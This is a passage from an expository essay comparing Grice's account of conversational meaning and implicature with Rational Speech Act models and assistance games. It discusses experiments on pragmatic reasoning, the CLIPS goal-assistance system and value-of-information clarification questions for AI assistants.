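These figures are less impressive than they look, because few of the trials tested pragmatic reasoning. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the trials, and that reasoning could not identify the object in about 40 per cent. Listeners could work out the answer by considering the other words the speaker could have used in only about 17 per cent. In three new experiments, they compared RSA with a listener who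 uses only the literal meaning and the prior. RSA predicted people's choices well, but no better than the literal listener did. People chose informative words when speaking, but rarely took this into account when listening.

An earlier replication that Sikos and colleagues discuss gives Grice more support. Participants saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Before hearing a word, 12 per cent expected the speaker to mean the green circle and 30 per cent the green square. Given the word "green", 64 per cent chose the green circle, presumably because a speaker who meant the square would have said "square". With those priors, a literal listener would choose the green circle 29 per cent of the time, and the 2012 model predicts 38 per cent, so participants drew the implicature more strongly than RSA predicts. But when the word was "circle", 65 per cent chose the blue circle, which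 most participants had expected from the start.

Each participant in the disputed experiments saw a single screen and had no real partner, so they had little reason to think hard about the speaker. Such experiments are a weak test of ordinary conversation, but they show that a high correlation is not enough to establish that listeners reason about speakers.

Deeper reasoning seems to be rare. According to Goodman and Frank, participants in several experiments did no better than chance when the answer required more steps than the basic model has, though in a later study about 15 per cent showed some sign of taking those extra steps.

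Children sometimes fail even at the basic step. In one experiment, most five-year-olds accepted the sentence "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had. But three-year-olds show signs of success in games where the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. One explanation is that the five-year-olds could do the reasoning but didn't think of the word "all".

Researchers have also added RSA to language models. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), the models interpreted clues much as people do even without RSA, but adding it significantly improved the clues they gave.

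### What the model keeps and what it drops

RSA keeps Grice's cooperative speaker and his method of asking what else she could have said. Goodman and Frank describe it as replacing the maxims with a single version of the cooperative principle, in which the speaker maximises her utility. Much of what the maxims require follows from this. She avoids false statements because they would lead a literal listener to rule out the truth, and she prefers informative ones because they make him more confident of the truth. If the modeller subtracts a penalty from her utility for long or unusual expressions, she is also brief. For her to be relevant, the modeller also has to specify the topic and count only information that bears on it.

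RSA has no separate maxims, so its listener has no violations to notice. The listener compares every utterance with its alternatives, whether or not the utterance is odd. Grice's reader, by contrast, notices that the letter gives too little information and looks for an explanation.

The model also leaves out the recognition of intention, which was central to Grice's definition of meaning. The RSA speaker wants the listener to believe something, but she chooses her words for a literal listener who never considers what she intends. The pragmatic listener considers why she chose them, but the formulas don't require her to want or rely on this. If Mr X's informant were an RSA speaker, he would choose between the photograph and the drawing only by how strongly each would convince a literal Mr X, whereas Grice held that only the drawing could mean anything.

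## Where the game models and Grice's account part

Grice looked for a reason to expect cooperation in conversation by comparing it to two people working on a stranded car. The driver has some hope that a passer-by will help, but she expects much more of him once he joins her under the bonnet. They share an immediate aim, what each does depends on what the other does, and neither simply walks off before both are content to stop. Grice gave up this comparison as a complete account because it fits quarrels and letters badly, but he kept the idea that talk is one kind of purposive behaviour.

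An engineer could model the repair as an assistance game with few changes. The driver knows which parts she needs, the helper does not, and both want the car to run. But the game models and Grice's account differ in several ways, only some of which matter for a machine whose only task is to learn the goal.

### Informing someone and getting something done

In an assistance game, the human wants the task done and informs the robot only to the extent that this helps get it done. The speaker in the basic RSA model instead wants the listener to believe the truth, regardless of what the listener then does.

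Suppose it is raining, and a robot packing a woman's bag assigns rain a probability of 60 per cent. It packs an umbrella whenever that probability is above 30 per cent. An RSA speaker with α = 1 who can say either "It's raining" or "Good morning" gives them weights of 1 and 0.6, so she mentions the rain 62.5 per cent of the time. The human in an assistance game gains nothing by mentioning it, because the robot will pack the umbrella anyway, so she stays silent if speaking takes any effort.

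Grice's theory of meaning explicitly separates what a speaker means from what he wants the hearer to do. A man might tell his wife that it is raining to get her to take an umbrella. If he relies only on her believing him, he means that it is raining, and his wish that she take an umbrella is not part of what he means. For the robot, though, the speaker's goal matters more than what she means. If she wants to stay dry, that is the goal the robot is trying to learn, and her remark about the weather is only evidence for it.

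A defender of Grice can reply that his definition also covers requests, where the intended effect is an action. Grice also admitted that he had written his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, and that they needed broadening to cover directing what others do. Later researchers have built RSA speakers who care about the listener's actions. The main remaining difference is over talk that serves no task. Grice counts a chat over the garden wall as cooperative because each person temporarily takes up the other's interests, whereas a human in an assistance game would chat only if the reward function rewarded it.

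### Where the interpretation starts

To work out an implicature, a hearer starts from what the words conventionally mean. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and another person replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer has to understand these words before he can wonder whether the friend is easily tempted or his colleagues are treacherous. RSA likewise starts from a table of which sentences are true in which states of the world.

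Ho and colleagues start from what an action achieves, because actions have no table of this kind. In their example, a cyclist riding beside a friend takes her hands off the handlebars and stays upright. Although the two have never agreed on what this means, the friend can see that she doesn't need her hands to balance. Because she did it while he was watching, he can also infer that she wants him to know this.

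An observer who reasons this way can interpret actions he has never seen before, provided he knows how the world works and what people tend to want. He has no basis for interpreting an action that achieves nothing by itself, such as pressing the blue or red button.

This is more a difference between sentences and actions than between Grice's account and the game. Grice's 1957 definition doesn't mention conventions, and he pointed out that certain gestures mean something without being conventional in any ordinary sense. He also thought that we should explain a word's general meaning by what people mean on particular occasions. Roughly, the general meaning is what people intend to achieve by using the word.

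The starting point affects what a designer has to supply. The robot needs the literal meanings of sentences if it interprets language, and a model of the tasks people do if it interprets actions.

### Grice's hard cases

Grice's account requires the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention to communicate, and the speaker to rely on that recognition. An assistance game requires neither, and the human need not want the robot to notice why she acted.

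The table applies both standards to cases from "Meaning". Under the formal test, behaviour is a signal if the person would have acted differently had the observer held a different belief.

| Case | Meant something, according to Grice | Signal by the formal test |
|---|---|---|
| Herod shows Salome the head to convince her that John is dead | No | Yes |
| A man shows Mr X the photograph | No | Yes |
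| The man shows Mr X the drawing | Yes | Yes |
| A woman frowns without thinking | No | No |
| A woman frowns to convey displeasure | Yes | Yes |
| A man throws a pound note out of the window so that a miser will leave the room | No | No |
| The man points the miser to the door | Yes | Yes |

The miser goes after the pound note whatever he thinks the man who threw it wants, so the note is not a signal. The game models' standard and Grice's differ only on Herod and the photograph. In Herod's case, the difference doesn't affect what Salome should believe, because the severed head is equally strong evidence however she comes across it.

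Suppose Mr X initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his wife is having an affair, and that the photograph is 50 times as likely to exist if she is. Seeing the photograph raises his estimate to 85 per cent, whether somebody shows it to him or leaves it in his room by accident.

When Mr X sees a drawing, he has to consider why somebody made it. In The Open University's *Grice*, the drawing is a sketch of matchstick figures, which could be a warning or a strange fantasy. Suppose Mr X starts with a 10 per cent probability that there is an affair. A man who wanted to inform him would draw the scene half the time if the affair were real and 1 per cent of the time if it were not. A man who was only doodling would draw it 1 per cent of the time in either case. If Mr X is sure that the man wants to inform him, the probability of an affair rises to 85 per cent. If he is sure that the man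 was doodling, it stays at 10 per cent. If he thought the two motives equally likely before seeing the drawing, it rises to 74 per cent.

Grice's distinction therefore has a counterpart in the joint belief about a person's goal and whether she is signalling. Mr X's conclusion depends on whether he thinks the man is signalling when he is shown the drawing, but not when he is shown the photograph. A robot that is unsure why a person did something needs this distinction, but it can get it from the probabilities without a definition of meaning. The boundary between the two cases can also change, because where people can easily fake photographs, Mr X has to ask why somebody made this one, as he does with the drawing.

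Grice raises the frown as a difficulty for his own account. An onlooker who sees a woman frown deliberately concludes that she is displeased, just as he would if the frown were spontaneous, so recognising her intention seems to add nothing. Grice answers that the deliberate frown has this effect only if the onlooker thinks she means it to convey displeasure. If he thought she was frowning to rehearse for a play, he would learn little about her mood.

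The difference between a spontaneous frown and a deliberate one matters to a robot mostly when the person doesn't frown. Suppose a displeased woman frowns spontaneously 60 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time if she also frowns on purpose when the robot needs to know. When she is content, she frowns 5 per cent of the time. If the robot starts with an even belief, a frown raises the probability that she is displeased to 92 per cent if all her frowns are spontaneous and to 95 per cent if some are deliberate. If she doesn't frown, the probability falls to 30 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, because in the second she would probably have frowned to tell the robot that something was wrong.

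None of these calculations uses Grice's further condition, that the woman relies on the robot recognising her intention. The best reason to include it is that people often try to make their intention plain, for instance by catching someone's eye before they point. Ho and colleagues suggest that their model could produce such a move as part of a larger plan, in which the demonstrator first establishes that she has something to communicate. Her policy would then depend on whether the observer thinks she is signalling, as well as on what he thinks her goal is. That dependence would bring the model much closer to Grice's account, but most assistance games leave it out.

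### Evidence that nobody meant to give

A robot in an assistance game updates its belief about a person's goals by the same rule whether it observes a remark, a detour or a dirty plate. It weighs each possible goal by how likely the observation would be if the person had that goal. On Grice's account, much of this evidence is not part of what the person means.

Grice reached this position by criticising the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, who had explained a sign's meaning roughly by its tendency to produce an attitude in the audience and to be produced by that attitude in the speaker. Grice objected that putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance, even though many people put one on when they are about to go to a dance, and those who see them often conclude that they are going. Similarly, "Jones is an athlete" tends to make people believe that Jones is tall, though the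 speaker hasn't said or meant anything about his height.

Stevenson's theory is close to how an IRL robot interprets behaviour. The robot is right to treat its owner's clothes as evidence of his goal. If it has learned that he wears a tailcoat only to dances, seeing him in one gives it as good a reason to order a taxi as being told where he is going.

Grice can accept all of this because he was asking a different question. He wanted to know what it is to tell somebody something. A man who puts on a tail coat and then stays at home hasn't told anybody that he is going to a dance, so he hasn't misled anybody. If he had told the robot that he was going, he would have little reason to complain about the taxi fare. The distinction matters whenever a machine has to separate what its owner asked for from what it guessed.

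Another of Grice's cases shows that a robot may need to treat some acts as signals even though Grice denies that they mean anything. A man leaves the china that his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. Grice denies that the man means anything by this, because the pieces themselves are enough to show her what happened. A cleaning robot that treats the pieces as a cue will conclude that nobody has had time to sweep up, and will clear them away. If it considers that the man may have left them there on purpose, it has a reason to leave them alone. The robot has to distinguish signals from cues and also recognize that this signal is for somebody else. The standard assistance game can't represent a signal meant for somebody else, because the robot is the only observer.

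### Brevity and relevance without maxims

In the game, the number of screws Grice's helper should hand over follows from the point penalties, not from a maxim of quantity. Suppose the pair loses 0.1 points for each screw handed over and 1 point for an extra trip to the toolbox. If the other person needs four screws, the pair loses 0.4 points when the helper hands over four, 0.6 when the helper hands over six, and 1.4 when the helper hands over two and has to go back for the rest.

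By this calculation, the helper's best choice can also be to give more than she needs. If she is equally likely to need four or six, handing over four has an average penalty of 1.0, because half the time he has to make a second trip. The penalty for handing over six is still 0.6, so he should bring six.

Grice was unsure about the rule against giving too much information, because the excess might only waste time, as two extra screws do. But he added that it can also mislead, because hearers may think there is some particular point to it. A driver who needs four screws and gets six may start looking for two more holes. This also follows from the model in a game with a pragmatic listener, because if the helper usually brings exactly the right number, six screws are evidence that the job needs six.

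The game also provides a measure of relevance, which Grice found very difficult to define. A remark is relevant to the extent that it improves the listener's later actions. By this measure, the oven cloth in Grice's example becomes relevant only when the cake is ready to come out of the oven.

Grice's defenders can point out that this definition works only after somebody has written down the possible goals, the rewards and the penalty for each remark. Nobody could write that list for a casual conversation, whose direction Grice says may be very indefinite. He also mentions other kinds of maxims, such as "Be polite", which can produce their own implicatures. A modeller can add a reward for politeness, but that reward is a maxim under another name. Deriving brevity and relevance is still an advantage for a robot with a well-defined task, because the designer doesn't have to decide separately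 how much information is enough.

### Asking for what the other person should fetch

In a physical task, a person who asks for help could often have done the job herself, and a listener can use this to work out what she wants. In a 2010 experiment by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello, an adult made an ambiguous request to toddlers. Two identical objects lay at the same distance from the child, one near the adult and one further away. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that children fetched the far object more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full. An adult with free hands could easily have picked up the near one.

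Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, tested whether adults choose their words with this in mind. They recruited 28 students and analysed the choices of 21. On each trial, the student knew which of five coloured shapes on a grid was the target. The student could walk to it or send a nearer partner a free message naming one colour or one shape. Reaching the target earned 40 cents, and each step cost 5 cents. The partner was a program, though the researchers told the students that it was intelligent and wanted to help.

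In the simple trials, a word such as "circle" might fit both the target and a purple circle between the two players. Putting a barrier next to the partner lengthened the partner's route to the purple circle, so fetching that circle became the student's job, and "circle" could sensibly mean only the target. Students chose the useful word 91 per cent of the time when the barrier was next to the partner and 77 per cent when it was next to themselves. They also decided faster when it was next to the partner, taking 4.9 seconds on average instead of 7.0.

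The RSA speaker that Yun and colleagues simulated did the opposite. It never chose the useful word when the barrier was next to the partner, and chose it 17.5 per cent of the time otherwise. The speaker assumed a listener who considered only the words, so it expected the partner to walk to the purple circle as often as to the target. A longer route to the wrong item therefore lowered the expected value of using the word.

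In harder trials that required reasoning about both words and distances, the students' word choices hardly changed (65 and 63 per cent), although the students were still faster when the barrier was next to the partner. Yun and colleagues suggest that five items may have been too many for people to reason about.

These results are evidence against models in which the listener ignores the task, but RSA can already include the task through the listener's prior. If the listener gives a low prior probability to items the speaker would have fetched herself, he will interpret "circle" as the students seem to have expected. The experiment supports considering the task when asking Grice's question about what else the speaker could have done, and is weaker evidence against asking that question at all.

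Stacy and colleagues had already built a model that combines the two. In their "Imagined We", each partner imagines a single planner who directs both of them, much like the coordinator used to solve assistance games. A message changes which goal that planner appears to have, and the new goal determines what the two people do. The speaker values the message by the result:

E[U(signal, goal)] = Σ P(a | signal) × U(a, goal)

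Here a is an action and U is its reward minus its cost. The probability P(a | signal) comes from averaging over the goals that fit the signal. The speaker then chooses among signals in a noisily rational way.

The researchers tested this on simulated pairs in a similar grid task, using only trials in which asking for help was the best choice. With nine items, every message fitted at least two. The Imagined We pairs earned 71.5 per cent of what they could have earned with full information. Pairs that considered only who was better placed to fetch each item earned 19.4 per cent, because the receiver often misunderstood the message. Pairs that used a version of RSA adapted to include walking earned 3.7 per cent, mostly because the speaker calculated that sending a message would be useless.

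With six items, the Imagined We pairs that reasoned least about each other earned 78 or 64 per cent, depending on where the barrier was, while the RSA pairs that reasoned most earned 50 or 45 per cent. Knowing who should do what can therefore replace a lot of nested reasoning, at least in this task and against baselines the researchers designed themselves.

In *Solving Signaling Ambiguity Through Cooperation*, Stacy, Yun and colleagues then test people on cases where reasoning about words and reasoning about the task favour different items. Suppose the items are a green square, a green triangle and an orange triangle, and the message is "green". A speaker who wanted the square could have said "square", so reasoning about words favours the green triangle. But the green triangle is nearer to the speaker, who could have fetched it herself, so reasoning about the task favours the square.

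The 51 participants chose the task-based reading 57 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from half. Individuals were much more consistent, and 39 of the 51 clearly preferred one reading. The experiment included trials that people could solve by thinking about words alone or distances alone, which might have suggested those strategies. When the researchers dropped these trials, 40 new participants chose the task-based reading 62 per cent of the time, significantly more than half. In both experiments, people were faster and more confident when they chose the task-based reading.

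A Bayesian listener would treat these theories as compatible, because the speaker could have either said a different word or walked to the item herself. Suppose the items are equally likely beforehand and the speaker chooses words by the RSA rule with α = 1. If she wants the square, she says "green" 1/3 of the time. If she wants the triangle, she fetches it herself with probability p and otherwise says "green" half the time, so she says "green" with probability (1 − p)/2. The square is therefore the better guess when p is above 1/3. If she always picked the clearest word, "green" would mean the triangle for any p below 1. The speaker was in fact a program, and participants who disagreed may therefore have been making different assumptions about it.

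### When interests conflict

The human and the robot in an assistance game receive the same reward for everything that happens. Grice's account of cooperation requires much less shared interest, since he allows that two people mending a car together may each want to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

Suppose driving off is worth 10 points, being left behind is worth 0, and each of them has an even chance of getting away first. A working car is then worth 5 points on average to each, so both have a reason to hand over the right screws and be honest about the engine. But unlike players in an assistance game, who have no reason to hide anything from each other, neither has a reason to tell the other where the keys are.

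People who formalise Grice often ignore this difference. According to Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2009), in *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, people usually model Gricean cooperation by giving speaker and hearer the same payoffs. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, prove that Gricean cooperation and shared payoffs are equivalent in their own formal version of his principles. That version includes a strong rule that a hearer normally adopts any goal the speaker openly reveals. They expect followers of Grice to object that a hearer should adopt only as much of the goal as the conversation requires. They reply that without the strong rule, nothing explains why someone who is asked a question would adopt the questioner's purpose.

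If one player's gain is always the other's loss, no information can pass between them because, as Franke and colleagues put it, there is no reason to inform an enemy or to believe one. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez note in *Communication and Common Interest* that many biologists think some cost of signalling is essential to keeping signals honest once interests diverge. For people, that cost may be the consequences liars face.

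Franke and colleagues also ask why people with their own interests inform one another so readily. People compete to speak, and listeners check whether what they hear is accurate and new. If information were a favour to be repaid, speakers would instead keep track of which listeners owed them something. Franke and colleagues adopt Dessalles's proposal that informing others earns status. Because listeners can choose whom to listen to, a speaker who wants to keep their attention has to be truthful, clear and to the point. This gives self-interested people a reason to follow Grice's maxims most of the time. Grice had hoped to find such a reason but was not sure he could.

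A reader can draw implicatures even from a writer who wants to prevent them. In Grice's letter of reference, a teacher praises only his student's English because he wants the reader to realise that the student is no good at philosophy. A different teacher might want the student to get the job whatever the truth is, but not dare to lie. This teacher would say that the student was good at philosophy if it were true, so when he praises only the student's English, the reader still concludes that the student is weak at philosophy, against the teacher's wishes.

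Franke and colleagues analyse a bumper sticker, "Most Israelis voted for peace", in the same way. Someone using it in an argument would have written "all" if that were true, so readers conclude that not all Israelis did, although that conclusion weakens the argument.

Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product says so. The seller with the second-best product cannot truthfully say the same, and if she is vague, buyers know that hers isn't the best. The same reasoning applies to each lower-quality product, until no seller can conceal the quality of what she sells.

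The argument has a gap when the buyer only has to decide whether the product is good or bad. If most products are good, a buyer may assume that this one is too. Sellers can then stay vague, and nobody does better by changing. Franke and colleagues close the gap by supposing that a few listeners are naive and choose at random among the possibilities that a message literally allows. If 2 per cent of buyers are naive, a vague seller of a good product has a 1 per cent chance that the buyer will think it bad, so she prefers to say that it is good. Buyers can then infer that a vague seller's product is bad. A little noise helped the human and robot building with blocks get out of a bad equilibrium in much the same way.

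Sometimes a speaker openly declines to help. If someone answers "Where are you going?" with "Out", the hearer learns that she doesn't want to say more. Franke and colleagues argue that most theories based on full cooperation can't easily explain this. Grice at least described such cases, saying that a speaker can opt out of the cooperative principle by making it plain that she is unwilling to cooperate.

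Pretending to cooperate is a harder problem for Grice's account. Asher and Lascarides discuss the testimony of a man called Bronston. A prosecutor asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction.

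The prosecutor had evidence that Bronston had held an account, so he could not assume that Bronston was trying to give a true and informative answer. He still took the reply as a "no". Asher and Lascarides argue that a hearer using only Grice's principles would have had no more reason to draw this conclusion than if Bronston had said that he was six feet tall.

A follower of Grice might reply that the hearer works out what the answer would have conveyed if the speaker had been cooperating. Asher and Lascarides don't think this is enough. In another of their examples, Justin, a jealous man, asks Janet whether she has been seeing her old boyfriend, and she replies that the boyfriend has mononucleosis, which implies that she hasn't. Justin suspects that she isn't cooperating, but he would still be justified in being angry if he found out that she had seen the boyfriend. An implicature that holds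 only in an imaginary conversation would not explain why his anger would be justified.

In their account, Bronston and Janet are "rhetorically cooperative", meaning that they say the kind of thing a cooperative speaker would say. The implicature arises whether or not the speaker's and hearer's interests agree, but it is "safe" only when they do. The hearer can then rely on it as something the speaker has committed herself to. Justin can understand what Janet wants him to think without believing it.

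A machine that listens to people who have their own interests would need two estimates, one of what the speaker wants it to believe and one of what is true. It could still use Bayes' rule, but the likelihood would have to model a speaker with her own payoffs. In an assistance game, the robot can usually treat the two estimates as the same, because the human has little to gain by deceiving a partner who shares her reward.

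## Instructions read together with actions

When a woman carrying a box says "Can you hold that door?", a helper can work out which door she means from her words and the direction she is walking. Either clue alone could fit several doors, but together they usually leave only one.

In an assistance game, an utterance is one more action open to the human. It has its own likelihood, P(u | s, θ), the probability that she would say u in state s if her goal were θ. A robot that sees her move and hears her speak multiplies the two likelihoods:

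P(θ | a, u) ∝ P(u | s, θ) × P(a | s, θ) × P(θ)

The product assumes that, for a given goal and situation, her words don't depend on which of several good moves she made. Unlike most other actions, speaking helps with the task only through what the listener does next.

### Choosing words for what they will cause

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who chooses her words for this reason. In its game, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add a point, stripes subtract one, and plain mushrooms keep the value of their colour. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and a tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. The guide knows what every kind is worth, but can see only the first patch.

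Before the tourist sets off, she can give either one instruction or one description. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to pick. A literal listener picks that kind if it is there and otherwise chooses at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener rules out every reward function that gives blue a different value, then makes a noisily rational choice based on the average of the rest.

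Unlike the speaker in the basic RSA model, this guide wants the tourist to score well over H patches, where H is called the horizon:

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

U_present is the score the tourist can expect in the first patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average score in a later patch. A longer horizon means the tourist will act independently for longer.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a plain red one and a plain blue one. The table compares three true sentences, using the literal listener from the study:

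| The guide says | First patch | Average later patch | Total for 1 patch | Total for 2 | Total for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 3.37 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

If the tourist will visit only one patch, the instruction is the guide's best choice. If there are two patches, she should warn the tourist about blue mushrooms, which helps a little now and a lot later. If there are four, she should talk about green mushrooms, although none are in sight. The simulated speaker in the study also switched from the instruction to blue and then to green as the number of patches increased.

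A listener who takes the instruction literally learns which mushroom to pick but nothing about the reward function. A pragmatic listener can also infer that the guide probably thinks the spotted red mushroom is the best of the three, but still doesn't know the value of green. A description gives the exact value of one feature, which applies in every patch.

The pragmatic listener also has to know how far ahead the guide was thinking. Sumers and colleagues have it infer the reward weights w and the horizon together:

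P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The sum is over possible horizons. Guides who consider only the first patch tend to give instructions, so an instruction is evidence of a short horizon, and the listener generalises from it more cautiously. This caution mattered in simulations for a companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), where a listener that wrongly assumed a long horizon did worse than one that took the words literally.

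The researchers then asked people to be the guide. The 99 participants who passed the checks each advised 28 tourists by choosing a sentence from menus. The itinerary showed whether the tourist would visit one, two or four patches. As the model predicts, participants mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. Of the 99 participants, 96 used both.

From these sentences, a literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 points per later patch, and a listener that inferred the horizon 0.94. The best possible average is 1.75. Most of the improvement came from instructions. A listener that always assumed a horizon of one patch earned 0.83. A listener that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, and Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't follow the model exactly. The sentences also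 helped a learner that could then learn from its own picks. Over 25 picks, it fell 12.1 points short of perfect choices if it had heard nothing, and 9.6 points short if it had first made the pragmatic inference.

Under the model, a guide who cares only about the tourist's score should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 so that the tourist is sure to pick the spotted mushroom. Participants departed from the model most clearly by regularly choosing the true sentence even when the false one would have earned more. This behavior is closer to Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false than to a pure assistance game. A listener could therefore safely infer more from a description than the model allows.

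### A request for a red key

The guide in the mushroom game only talks. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant for people who talk while they work. Their system, CLIPS, treats the human and the assistant as a team with one plan. It assumes that she produces her behaviour in four steps:

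1. She has a goal g, such as reaching the yellow gem in a maze of locked doors.
2. She works out a joint plan π for both players. The plan chooses each pair of actions in a noisily rational way, favouring those with a low expected cost of reaching the goal.
3. She carries out her part and expects the assistant to carry out its own.
4. At any point she may speak. She looks ahead in the plan, leaves out routine steps, and selects a few important actions at random, such as "you hand me Key 2". She then puts them into ordinary words.

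A language model supplies the probability of the wording. Given a few examples of commands paired with sentences, it calculates how likely the sentence u is as a way of expressing a command c. CLIPS adds this up over all the commands that the plan could have produced:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

It then multiplies the prior for each goal and plan by the probability of everything she has said and done. The calculation leaves out the assistant's own actions. If it included them, an assistant that had stood still so far would treat its idleness as part of her plan and conclude that her goal needed no help.

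In one test problem, the human says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Some made-up numbers can illustrate how CLIPS picks one. Suppose there are four gems, and she is equally likely to want each of them. She needs Key 2 for the yellow gem, Key 4 for the green one, and both Key 1 and a blue key for the red one. The blue gem needs no red key. Her first few steps have a probability of 0.4 if she wants the yellow or blue gem, and 0.1 if she wants the green or red one. The probability that she would make this request is 0.3 if she wants the yellow or green gem, 0.001 if she wants the blue one, and 0.15 if she wants the red one, since she might have asked for the blue key instead.

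| Gem | Before | Her moves alone | Her words alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (Key 2) | 25% | 40% | 40% | 73% |
| Green (Key 4) | 25% | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Red (Key 1 and a blue key) | 25% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Blue (no red key) | 25% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Her moves fit yellow and blue equally well, and her words fit yellow and green equally well, so together they favour yellow. The assistant then takes the action it expects to waste the fewest moves. If fetching a key she doesn't need wastes six moves, Key 2 wastes 1.6 moves on average, Key 4 wastes 4.9 and Key 1 wastes 5.5, so the assistant fetches Key 2.

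The same rule covers requests that are incomplete or remain ambiguous. When the human asked for one red key but needed two, CLIPS fetched both. When she asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to two of the gems she might want. In a simulated house, she put three plates on the table and asked for the forks and knives, and the assistant had to infer that she wanted three of each.

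Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze, and 100 people judged the same kind of problem. These are the results from 2024:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan, compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction following | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
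| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone helped very little. The researchers wrote many of the problems to be ambiguous, which favours a method that combines words and actions. In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The literal assistant needed 48 per cent more steps.

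CLIPS is "pragmatic" in a weaker sense than the mushroom listener, because it models a speaker who summarises her plan without considering what the assistant already believes. By the formal test, her words are therefore cues. The system also has to evaluate every possible goal in turn, which was feasible because no problem had more than twelve.

### Guessing and asking

GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, saw only the final frame of each maze and no worked examples. Its score is weak evidence about current models. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), researchers gave newer models incomplete instructions from a speaker whose meaning was clear from the context. Without examples or advice on how to fill the gaps, GPT chose the intended meaning 98 per cent of the time, Claude 92.4 per cent and Gemini 88.8 per cent.

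The models also dealt with a second speaker, for whom the natural interpretation was often wrong. When feedback suggested that it was probably wrong again, Claude still chose it 92.4 per cent of the time, GPT 79 per cent and Gemini 70 per cent. Some people in the same position keep the natural interpretation with less confidence, while others begin to choose more randomly. An assistant that can talk could also ask for clarification.

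CLIPS never asks questions, because it chooses each action as though its uncertainty would disappear straight afterwards, which leaves no benefit in finding out more. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which questions are actions. The state includes the conversation so far as well as the outside world. The players can exchange requests, questions, answers and corrections, and either may be able to end the conversation. They share a reward for the final result, minus a penalty for the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help.

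Suppose a user asks when the World Cup starts, and the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance she means the men's tournament and a 20 per cent chance she means the women's. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering at once about the men's tournament has an expected value of 0.8. Let c be the burden of asking which one she means, including the effort of her reply. Asking first is then worth 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.2.

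The result changes if she can correct a mistake, with each correction reducing the value by k. Answering at once is then worth 0.8 + 0.2(1 − k), because one time in five she has to send a correction and then gets the right answer. Asking is better only if c is below 0.2k, so the assistant should never ask if a correction is no more trouble than a question.

But some mistakes do damage before anyone can correct them. Suppose the request is to delete a folder, and deleting the wrong one is worth −10. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the assistant should ask even if the question is a considerable nuisance.

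A common alternative is for the assistant to keep asking whichever question would reduce its uncertainty the most, until it is sure enough. This can waste the user's time. Asking which of ten cheeses she prefers removes a lot of uncertainty, but the answer is useless if there is only one cheese in the kitchen.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, estimates these values with a language model. The model generates several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answer under each guess, and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing the answer. The assistant asks the best question if its value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now. REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

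The first test used questions whose answers depend on what the user means. Another language model, which was given the intended meaning, simulated the user. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR was more accurate than versions of the same models that reasoned step by step and decided whether to ask a question. Two methods based on reducing uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR was the most accurate. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was also the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total than before.

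Without REVOIR, the reasoning models rarely asked questions, and they asked fewer when the researchers had them reason for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers instead of checking whether they had understood the request. A model can therefore be good at guessing what people mean but poor at recognising when to ask.

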